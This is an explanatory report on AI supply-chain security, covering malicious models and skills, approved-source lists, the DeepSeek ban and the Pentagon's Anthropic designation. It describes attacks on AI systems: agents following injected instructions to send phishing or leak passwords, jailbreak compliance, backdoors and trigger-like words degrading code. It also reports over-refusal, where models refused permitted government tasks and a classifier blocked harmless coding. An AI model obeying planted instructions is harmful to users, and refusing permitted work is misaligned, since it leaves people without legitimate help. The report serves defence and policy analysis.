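5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 0.000022, or about 1 in 45,000

The first rate is about 5,400 times the second. If the company used them as *p* in the example without a list, the expected loss would be about $60 million with the first and $11,000 with the second. The $60 million is unrealistic because it would require about 12 malicious skills a year to get past the checks and each to do a full $5 million of new damage, but there would be little left to steal after the first few.

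Some of the gap may be real, because skills and models are different products and writing a skill is much easier than convincingly altering a model. But neither count measures the chance that this company will install something malicious.

Both counts treat all uploads equally, while a company chooses what it installs. Its risk would be lower than the average if it never considered a cryptocurrency skill or an "uncensored" model, but could be higher if it chose from a list of trending items, where the fake Privacy Filter reached first place. One campaign accounted for nearly all of Koi's count, so the rate would probably be lower in a month without such a campaign.

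Another problem is that a scan can count only what it recognises. If it finds a fraction *s* of the malicious artefacts, and raises no false alarms, then:

true rate = measured rate ÷ *s*

Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and extra data in the files. If it caught nearly all the malicious models, *s* is close to 1 and the true rate is about 1 in 45,000. If most malicious GGUF models had a backdoor in the weights and the scan caught only 1% of all malicious models, the true rate would be about 1 in 450. Nobody knows *s*. There is no evidence that backdoored models are that common, but the scan could not have shown that they are rare. The measured rate is therefore least reliable for the attacks that are hardest to detect, and a list of approved sources would be most useful against those attacks.

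The chance for approved sources is even harder to estimate, because a single company will see very few failures. Suppose it has taken 1,000 artefacts from approved sources and found nothing wrong with any of them. If the artefacts were independent and the checks perfect, the highest value of *p* that would still be reasonably consistent with this record satisfies

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

This gives *p* ≈ 0.003, or 3 divided by the number of artefacts. The company could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 330 were malicious. To support the example's figure of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 artefacts with no failures, which would take 1,500 years at 200 a year. So any small figure for approved sources is mostly a judgement about the suppliers.

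The company can still use the formula if it turns the question around. Suppose, again for illustration, that running the list costs $50,000 a year. With weak checks and wide permissions, the list pays for itself if it reduces *p* by more than

$50,000 ÷ (200 × 0.5 × $5,000,000) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

With strong checks and isolation, the reduction would have to be more than 1 in 100. The company only has to know whether *p* is likely to be above or below these values, not its exact value. For skills from an open marketplace, *p* seems likely to exceed 1 in 10,000, since even the most conservative count of confirmed attacks, by Liu and colleagues, gave a rate 16 times higher. For models, the measured rate is below 1 in 10,000, but hidden backdoors could put the true rate above it. A cautious company might therefore restrict the models that control agents with wide permissions and be less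 strict about the rest.

Keeping a record of every artefact that staff request, and of every one that fails a check, would also help. After a year or two, this record would reflect the company's own choices better than a count of everything on a public site, although it would not show problems that the checks failed to detect.

### When one supplier fails

An average can hide the chance of a disaster. In the example with approved sources, suppose first that the 200 artefacts come from 200 unrelated suppliers. The chance that a malicious artefact gets past the checks in a given year is about 1 in 1,000, and it would cause a loss of $5 million.

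Now suppose that all 200 come from one supplier, and that an attacker who broke into it would tamper with all of them. The chance of this is 1 in 100,000. If the checks caught half, the other 100 could cost $500 million in total. The expected loss is the same in both cases:

0.001 × $5,000,000 = $5,000

0.00001 × $500,000,000 = $5,000

A company that could survive losing $5 million might not survive losing $500 million, so it shouldn't treat the two as equal. The $500 million is an upper limit, because the attacker couldn't steal the same documents 100 times. But the checks might also fail together. If the attacker used the same trick in every file, a scanner that missed it once would probably miss it every time.

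An approved-source list can increase this kind of risk. It replaces many suppliers with a few, which probably lowers the chance of a bad artefact but makes the failure of any one supplier more serious. That failure would also affect other companies with similar lists at the same time. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an attack on one widely used library can affect thousands of AI applications at once. Outside investigators and replacement products might then be hard to get, and an insurer would receive many claims together.

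The company should therefore work out what would happen if each major supplier turned malicious, as well as the average. For the gpt-oss assistant, the worst case might be an attack on the software that runs the model, because that software has access to every question, document and answer. The company could limit the damage by running the software without internet access and storing passwords for other systems elsewhere.

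Having a second supplier ready would also help, because a company that had already tested another developer's model could switch to it quickly. The joint guidance suggests comparing several models or datasets on the same problem, since one that gives very different results may be compromised. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners accept that this may cost too much for low-risk systems. A comparison would also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in it.

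### A written approval rule

The company can turn its decisions into a rule that staff can apply without repeating the analysis. The time limits below are only examples.

1. *Admission.* The security team admits an artefact only after it has confirmed the source's exact account or address through the source's own website. It records who made the artefact, who has changed it since, and which base model it uses. It checks that the source fixes reported flaws promptly and still maintains the artefact. The file must pass tests in quarantine and must not run code when it loads, unless someone on the team has read that code. Download counts and likes are not evidence. The law may exclude some developers regardless of this rule.
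2. *Version.* An approval covers one version, which the team identifies by its hash. The company keeps a copy in an internal store and keeps the hash somewhere else. Every new version needs its own approval, and the team reviews urgent security fixes within one working day.
3. *Permitted use.* Each approval states which data the artefact may read, which functions it may call, which addresses it may contact and which actions a person must confirm. Any wider use needs a new approval.
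4. *Expiry.* Approvals last 12 months, or 6 months for anything that can take actions or reach the network. An approval ends at once if the source changes owner or closes its account.
5. *Exceptions.* A team may use an unapproved artefact for up to 30 days on an isolated machine with no passwords and no real customer data. A named manager signs the exception and records the reason. Nobody may renew it more than once.
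6. *Removal.* The security team may block an artefact on suspicion, before it has proof. It then finds every system that uses the artefact, disconnects them, replaces any passwords the artefact could have read, and keeps a copy for investigation.

The company would also keep a register of approvals. For the assistant, part of it might look like this.

| Artefact | What the approval covers | Permitted use | Ends |
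|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, compressed in-house | Hashes of OpenAI's release and the compressed copy | Read questions and documents, and request functions; no network access | After 12 months |
| Expense skill | Hash of the whole folder, including instructions saved from linked pages | Read receipts; no network access | After 6 months |
| Calendar server | Exact address and saved tool descriptions | Read and create entries; staff confirm invitations to outsiders | After 6 months, or when the operator changes |
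| Embedding model from a small firm | Hash of every file in the repository | Convert documents to numbers; no network access | After 12 months, or if the firm is sold |

The admission clause is less strict than the advice of the Coalition for Secure AI, which recommends refusing any model without proper provenance documents. That advice would be hard to apply at present, since the inventories that Erfan and colleagues generated for popular models were on average only about half complete. The company could instead admit a model with gaps in its history but give it narrower permissions, and keep the strict requirement for models that control agents.

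The rule covers the company's own compressed copy because people wrongly assume that a model is safe if they produced or stored it themselves, as the coalition also warns. An employee with access to the store could replace the file. A second person should confirm the approval of artefacts that can change data or send messages.

Approvals expire because control of a supplier may change over time, a risk the agencies raise in the joint guidance. Removal depends partly on suppliers reporting security incidents, which the agencies advise organisations to require in contracts. A company can negotiate this with the operator of the calendar server, but hardly with an unpaid developer who publishes a free skill, so somebody at the company has to watch for warnings about free artefacts.

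The company also needs to enforce the rule technically. If the assistant's machine can download files only from the internal store, a developer who forgets the rule gets an error message instead of an unapproved model. The calendar server is an exception, because the company holds no file to fix at one version. For that entry, the company has to rely on its judgement of the operator and send the server as little data as possible.

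## When do governments bar an AI developer as a supply-chain risk?

Most attackers in the earlier cases came between an honest developer and its users. Governments also worry that a developer might tamper with its own model, or that its home state might force it to. In December 2025, the US Congress barred the Pentagon from using models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American developer, as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Neither action required proof that the developer had tampered with a model.

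### Four reasons to distrust a developer

Official reasoning about risky developers often combines four claims that call for different evidence and different defences.

A developer might plant a backdoor, which testing cannot rule out.

A developer might also receive sensitive data, because anyone who uses its model through its website or app sends the developer their questions and documents. A government with power over the developer may be able to demand that data.

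A model might give slanted answers or write insecure code. These faults can appear without a trigger, so a tester can measure them by asking enough questions. Either bad intent or careless training can cause them.

Finally, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer, add restrictions or substitute a different model under the same name.

If the company with the gpt-oss assistant switched to an open-weight DeepSeek model and ran it on its own machine without internet access, only some of the claims would still apply.

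| Claim | DeepSeek's online service | Downloaded weights on an isolated machine |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Applies | Applies, though the model would have no way to send data out |
| Data sent abroad | Applies to everything users type or upload | Does not apply |
| Slanted or insecure output | Applies | Applies |
| Power to cut off or alter | Applies | Does not apply to the saved copy; DeepSeek could still withhold or change later versions |

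If the company gave the assistant internet access, a backdoor could again leak data. A ban based only on where DeepSeek stores its users' data would not need to cover the downloaded weights.

### Whom section 1532 covers

Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law on US defence policy, treats DeepSeek much more strictly than other developers (archived by AGORA as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*).

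The law gave the defence secretary 30 days to require that DeepSeek's AI be removed from the Pentagon's systems and devices. The same rule covers AI from High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, from anything High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from any firm in which it holds a stake of at least 20%. It also covers successor models. Contractors may not use any of this AI to perform a Pentagon contract, but this section of the law does not forbid them to use it in unrelated work.

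For a wider group of developers, the secretary only had to *consider* guidance to exclude AI that he determines is a risk to national security. The group includes developers based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and those under ownership, control or influence from these countries that has not been adequately limited. It also includes companies on either the US government's list of parties under trade restrictions or its list of firms linked to China's military. If the secretary issues the guidance, contractors may not use the excluded AI in Pentagon work either.

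Section 1532 bars only the DeepSeek and High Flyer group outright, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as prohibiting AI from all four countries.

The secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing, operations such as counterterrorism, or mission-critical functions. He must then take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk. The exception for mission-critical functions could cover almost any use that the Pentagon considers important enough.

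The ban applies to the AI itself, however the Pentagon obtains it, so an isolated copy of DeepSeek's weights would also need a waiver. Freshfields, a law firm, compares section 1532 with a provision of the defence act for 2019 that banned telecommunications equipment associated with Huawei. The firm advises that contractors need to investigate an AI product's origins and ownership to comply.

The act became law on 18 December 2025, so the 30 days ended on 17 January 2026. It is unclear how far the Pentagon has carried out the section. In April, the Congressional Research Service described the duties and suggested that Congress could oversee them, but reported no guidance on the wider group. A separate provision, section 6604, requires the director of national intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

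On 4 February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. It cited the amount of data that DeepSeek collects and the risk that a foreign government could demand that data. These are strong reasons to ban an app, but they hardly apply to model weights run on an isolated machine.

### What section 1513 asks of every supplier

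Section 1513 of the same act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), is closer to an ordinary threat model because it concerns how suppliers protect AI rather than where they come from. It requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework that covers insider threats, tampering, theft, counterfeit parts and poisoned data, as well as staff training and continuous monitoring. The framework applies to the weights, source code, training data and methods of AI that the Pentagon acquires, and to the software that tests whether the AI is trustworthy.

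The Pentagon must then write the framework's practices into its rules for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host this AI. The requirements must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing development.

A framework like this could address problems that a ban on named developers misses. An American supplier that let one employee change a model's weights without a second person's approval would not violate section 1532 but might fail a requirement under section 1513.

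The law sets no deadline for the framework or the contractor rules. It required only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, or by 16 June 2026 according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. The Pentagon is to build on its existing cyber security scheme for contractors, which, according to the same article, took years to finalise after Congress first required it in the 2020 defence act. It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered the report or has finished any part of the framework. A supplier could therefore be subject to the DeepSeek ban long before it has to meet any new standard for protecting its own models.

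### What tests of DeepSeek show about intent

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks covering ability, cost and security.

CAISI tested AI agents by giving them ordinary tasks and placing malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, agents that followed them sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI also gave the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training.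 R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, and the American models with 8%.

These results are a good reason not to give R1-0528 broad permissions in an agent, but they are weak evidence of sabotage by its developer. The attacker in both tests is an outsider, and a developer that did little safety training would get the same results without intending to.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This suggests that someone made deliberate choices, because Chinese rules require AI services to follow official political values. But a political slant that any user can see by asking a question is different from a hidden instruction to steal data. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, so tests by a group without that interest would be useful.

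CrowdStrike, an American security company, looked for something closer to a trigger. In November 2025, it reported tests of whether politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. The researchers ran the open weights themselves to avoid any filters on DeepSeek's online service. They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the surrounding details and ran each combination five times:

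50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 answers

Without the sensitive words, 19% of the code had security flaws. When the model was told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

The words that made the code worse had nothing to do with programming, so a programmer would be unlikely to notice the pattern. But the effect was too inconsistent to make a good weapon. The backdoor that Pallakonda's team built worked almost every time, whereas nearly three-quarters of the Tibet answers were free of flaws. With 121 versions to compare, chance may also have exaggerated the largest difference. CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that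 political training had taught the model to associate these words with something bad, and that this had affected unrelated behaviour.

Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported finding a planted backdoor, but their tests could not have ruled one out. Both tested models from 2025, and the results may not hold for later versions.

### How the Pentagon designated Anthropic

The clearest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful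 uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk. He also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Judge Lin observed, that would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

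On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no law authorised his order to those companies. On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, which led to separate court cases.

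| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
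| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |

The Pentagon set out its case in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model was a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also argued that the terms of use would give a private company a veto over operations.

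Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Claude Gov did not change by itself, Anthropic could not see what the military typed, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms. A new version had to replace the old one completely, and cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each version before approving it. The government did not rebut this evidence. It stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update.

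Judge Lin rejected that argument too. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic, based on the company's questions and public criticism. She held that section 3252 concerns "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Pentagon had not explained what milder measures it had considered, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

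The appeals court read the other statute more broadly. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they did not disagree with the California court's conclusions about section 3252, which requires more hostile conduct.

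In the appeal, the government again gave up the claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority instead relied on Anthropic's control of training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, which refused some prompts about the agency's work.

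The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin noted that Michael emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which she considered inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's speech, since it had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy.

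Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it in the statute, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms it disliked.

The designation under section 4713 remains in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The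 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

### Whether a contract dispute is a tampering risk

In a threat model for the Pentagon's use of Claude, the asset to protect would be the Pentagon's ability to carry out operations. The possible attacker would be Anthropic, which could interfere through a new version of the model. Each version is tested before it goes into use, so the remaining risk is a hidden change that the tests miss.

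That risk is real, but it applies to every developer whose model the Pentagon cannot fully inspect. To single out Anthropic, the Pentagon would need evidence that it was more likely than other developers to sabotage its model. Openly refusing contract terms is poor evidence of that. The attack depends on the Pentagon installing the next version, so a saboteur would have more reason to accept the terms and keep the Pentagon as a customer.

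A more plausible worry is that a future Claude might refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers lawful. But an ordinary refusal wouldn't depend on a secret trigger, so testers could find it by asking the model to do those tasks. The Pentagon could then keep using the old version for a while, though it would gradually fall behind newer models.

The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, makes the better argument for the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. An army that depends on one model is vulnerable if the maker stops supplying it, but the usual remedies for a supplier's power to cut off or alter its product are a second supplier, a saved copy and clear contract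 terms. The Pentagon could also stop buying from Anthropic, which the company had offered to help it do.

The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing each use separately, which might have been slow and expensive. But the court read the statute broadly. National Law Review warns that the government could now designate a software provider as a supply-chain risk for being able to push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Almost every supplier of online software can do both. A definition this broad may be lawful, but it no longer helps a buyer tell dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones.

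When a government designates a company as a supply-chain risk, the decision also binds other companies. A private firm can reject a supplier on a hunch and bear the consequences itself. A government should need better evidence before it forbids thousands of contractors to use a product in government work, and the official negotiating with the supplier should probably not write the risk assessment.

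### Origin as a ground for exclusion

One reason to bar developers by country is that inspection is unreliable. If testing cannot find a well-hidden backdoor, a buyer has to judge who might want to plant one and who could be forced to. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. An honest Chinese developer could later receive a secret order, and no background check would reveal it. For a military, one successful backdoor could also do far more damage than the crude password theft in most known cases. When a comparable model is available from a less worrying source, a buyer may lose little from a ban.

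This argument is strongest for agents with access to secrets or weapons, and weaker for a model that summarises public documents on an isolated machine, where a backdoor could do much less harm.

The main objection is that most tampering has little to do with the developer's nationality. Attackers used a stolen token to release malicious versions of LiteLLM, and criminals hid malware in GGUF models that they republished. Anyone who can get poisoned text onto the web may reach developers in every country. A ban on Chinese developers would not have stopped any of these attacks, and officials could become less careful with American products because the ban did not cover them.

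Foreign buyers can also make the coercion argument against American developers. In February 2026, the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on terms the company had refused. This was an open demand for access, not a secret order to plant a backdoor, but a foreign buyer could reasonably conclude that the US government can pressure American companies too.

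A model's origin is also hard to trace. Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and its successors, but doesn't specify whether that includes another company's fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model. Such a model might have a new name, and most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Comparing weights can reveal some hidden parents, but Bin Adil and Aamir's tool cannot detect distillation. For example, DeepSeek has published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on answers from its own R1 model. Comparing weights could identify Llama as the parent but miss DeepSeek's part in the training.

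A contractor that wanted to comply would therefore have to ask its suppliers which models they started from and whose outputs they used in training, and would often have to take their word for it.

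## How well does a list of approved sources work, and what does it cost?

A list of approved sources would have kept out most of the malicious artefacts that attackers published under unfamiliar names, but it would have let in those that arrived under a genuine name. Staff may also ignore the list, and the suppliers on it can fail, change owners or refuse a task.

### Twelve incidents and five controls

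The table applies five controls, one at a time, to incidents from the earlier sections. The verdicts come from analysis of the published accounts, not from an experiment, and assume the company applied each control properly.

An approved-publisher rule admits only accounts the company has named. Pinning keeps the company on the first version it approved, which predates the attack if a clean version existed. The signature check requires the artefact to be signed by its stated source. A non-executable format, such as safetensors, stores a model's weights without code. Isolation keeps passwords out of the artefact's reach, lets it contact only the addresses it needs, and prevents it from running downloaded programs.

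| Incident | Approved publisher | Pinned version | Verified signature | Non-executable format | Isolation and narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model | Stopped: unknown account | Nothing: malicious from the start | Stopped: no signature from Qwen's developer | Stopped: the attack needed a pickle file | Limited: code runs but cannot connect out |
| llama-3.2-1b-tuned | Stopped: new account | Nothing: malicious from the start | Nothing: the account could sign its own model | Nothing: Python files held the same code | Limited: no passwords to steal |
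| Mir2k's GGUF models | Stopped: unknown re-publisher | Limited: keeps out the later template, not the hidden program | Nothing: Mir2k could sign its own files | Stopped: the loader rejects extra data | Limited: little to steal |
| timdedid's GGUF models | Stopped: unknown re-publisher | Nothing: no clean version known | Nothing: timdedid could sign its own files | Nothing: the template held only instructions | Stopped: the agent cannot run the script |
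| Fake Privacy Filter | Stopped: Open-OSS is not openai | Nothing: malicious from the start | Stopped: no signature from OpenAI | Nothing: users ran a separate Python file | Stopped: the file cannot fetch its command |
| Reused account names (researchers' test) | Nothing: the name is on the list | Stopped: the new repository lacks that version | Stopped: the new owner lacks the key | Limited: blocks code, not altered weights | Limited: the attacker stays in the container |
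| ClawHub skills with fake requirements | Stopped, unless the list approves all of ClawHub | Nothing: malicious from the start | Nothing: the authors could sign them | Nothing: the harm was in the instructions | Limited: a user can still install the malware by hand |
| Paperclip clones | Stopped: not Paperclip's account | Limited: helps only those who installed before 11 July | Stopped: no signature from Paperclip | Nothing: the harm was in the instructions | Stopped: the agent cannot run the download |
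| postmark-mcp | Stopped if the list names only Postmark; otherwise nothing | Stopped: keeps version 1.0.15 | Nothing: the developer could sign the update | Nothing: a tool server needs code | Nothing: the tool must be able to send email |
| LiteLLM | Nothing: real name and token | Stopped: keeps an earlier version | Stopped if the thief could not reach the signing key | Nothing: a package needs code | Limited: fewer passwords to steal |
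| Ultralytics | Nothing: real project | Stopped: keeps an earlier version | Limited: only the later releases lacked attestations | Nothing: a package needs code | Limited: the miner reaches one machine |
| Malicious dataset at Hugging Face | Nothing: a public hub accepts strangers' files | Nothing: malicious from the start | Nothing: the attacker could sign it | Nothing: a settings file was enough | Limited: fewer passwords within reach |

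Approving publishers would have stopped seven of the 12 attacks, or eight if the company had approved only Postmark itself. Pinning would have stopped the reused names, postmark-mcp, LiteLLM and Ultralytics. Together, the two controls would have stopped 11, because each stops attacks that the other misses. A company that approves a publisher but automatically installs every new version loses much of this benefit.

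Isolation would have stopped only three attacks completely, but it would have helped in 11, more than any other single control. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written after the July breach, also recommends isolating whatever runs code and giving automated accounts few privileges and short-lived credentials.

The format column may understate the value of safer file formats. Nguyen and colleagues found that unsafe file loading was among the security problems developers reported most often. The signature column probably overstates the value of signatures, since many publishers do not sign their models.

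None of the 12 cases involved a known backdoor in a model's weights, so the table does not test the situation where the argument for choosing sources is strongest. Attackers would also adapt if more companies used lists, because they would have more reason to steal a publisher's login than to create a fake account.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Security teams have long used similar lists, called allowlists or whitelists, for ordinary programs. *Application whitelisting explained* (2012), from Australia's Defence Signals Directorate, describes a rule that lets a computer run only selected programs and code libraries.

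The Australian Signals Directorate's *'Top 4' strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions* recommends allowlisting, prompt updates to applications, prompt updates to operating systems, and tight limits on administrator accounts. According to the agency, the four together would counter at least 85% of the intrusion techniques that its response centre dealt with. That figure counts techniques rather than attacks. It doesn't separate the effect of allowlisting from that of the other three defences, or compare similar organisations with and without a list.

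AppControl.AI, which has a commercial interest in allowlisting, reported an even better result in *Every Microsoft DfE 2025 Attack Campaign Blocked* (2026). It started with 231 Microsoft threat reports and kept the 100 that described code running on Windows in enough detail. These included 33 attack campaigns, and the company concluded that allowlisting would have blocked them all. It based this on the reports and did not test the attacks. It also left out attacks that ran no code on Windows, which allowlisting would be least useful against. Even if all 33 verdicts are right, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9%, because at that rate the chance of blocking all 33 would still be about 4.5% (0.91^33 ≈ 0.045).

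Putting a list into practice also takes work. Australia's national auditor examined four government bodies and found them fairly good at allowlisting but disappointing on the top four security measures as a whole. iTnews' *The ANAO's application whitelisting audit is murky* criticizes the auditor for being vague about how it measured success.

These findings apply only partly to AI. An allowlist of programs could have blocked the Windows program that Mir2k hid in its models, but not the models themselves, because an approved program for running models will open any compatible file. Malicious code in a pickle file starts inside Python, which companies that build AI systems usually have to approve. A list for AI therefore has to cover both programs and the files they open.

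### When staff use unapproved tools

Employees who find the approved tools inadequate may use others without telling anyone, a practice known as shadow AI. Survey estimates of how common this is vary, partly because the questions differ.

HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. Between a fifth and a third used AI without the IT department's oversight. Many said their employers supplied no tools or no training, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.

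Other companies' surveys gave higher figures. BlackFog, a security company, surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and the US and found that 49% used AI tools their employer had not approved. Cybernews, which publishes security news, put the share at 59% among more than 1,000 American employees. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that the share was 93% among the executives and senior managers in that survey. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that Resume Now, a careers site, surveyed 1,020 employees and found that 76% used AI tools they had obtained themselves. Some of them may have had their employer's permission.

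These sponsors sell products or attract readers with such findings, so their figures deserve some caution. Verizon, which sells network and security services, found in usage data that 67% of users reached AI services on company devices through non-corporate accounts, according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). That figure would include personal accounts on services the employer had approved, so it does not measure the use of unapproved tools either.

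None of these figures shows that lists cause the problem. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 38% of organisations in IBM's 2026 study of data breaches required IT approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier. Many employees who use AI without oversight therefore probably work for organisations that have no list.

Some workers may not know what the list allows. A survey in Fortune (2026) found that 34% of workers did not know which AI tools their employer had approved, and only 21% had ever received a warning about AI policy. Yet 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for using unapproved tools. A company could avoid some of this conflict by publishing its list, offering an approved tool for each common task, and answering requests within days.

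The surveys also mainly cover services that anyone can open in a browser. It is harder for employees to bypass a list that the company enforces on its own servers.

### When suppliers fail together

A short list makes a company more dependent on each supplier. Adding a second supplier helps only if the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is

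0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Now suppose that each still has a 5% chance, but there is a 2% chance of a shared cause, such as a government order, that stops both. The rest of each supplier's risk is independent and comes to about 3.1% when the shared cause does not occur:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031² ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

The chance of losing both is more than eight times as high, although neither supplier looks riskier on its own.

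A shared cause of this kind arose in June 2026, when the US government acted to limit access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not immediately check nationality reliably, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company that had planned to switch from Fable 5 to GPT-5.6 might have had to wait for that too.

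The service that returned differed slightly from the one customers had approved. The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so Anthropic added a new classifier. As a result, more harmless coding and debugging requests are blocked than before, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that approves exact models would therefore need to approve Opus 4.8 too.

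Providers can also change a service without interrupting it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while customers could not go back to the earlier version. The test covered one narrow task, but the drop would have been a serious problem for a company whose product depended on that task.

A company without a list would also have lost Fable 5 in June, but it could have switched to another model the same day. A company that had approved only Fable 5 would have had to approve a replacement first. Approving a second model in advance avoids that delay. If the company stores that second model on its own machines, a provider cannot suspend it.

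### When a supplier changes owners

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. According to the same report, US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

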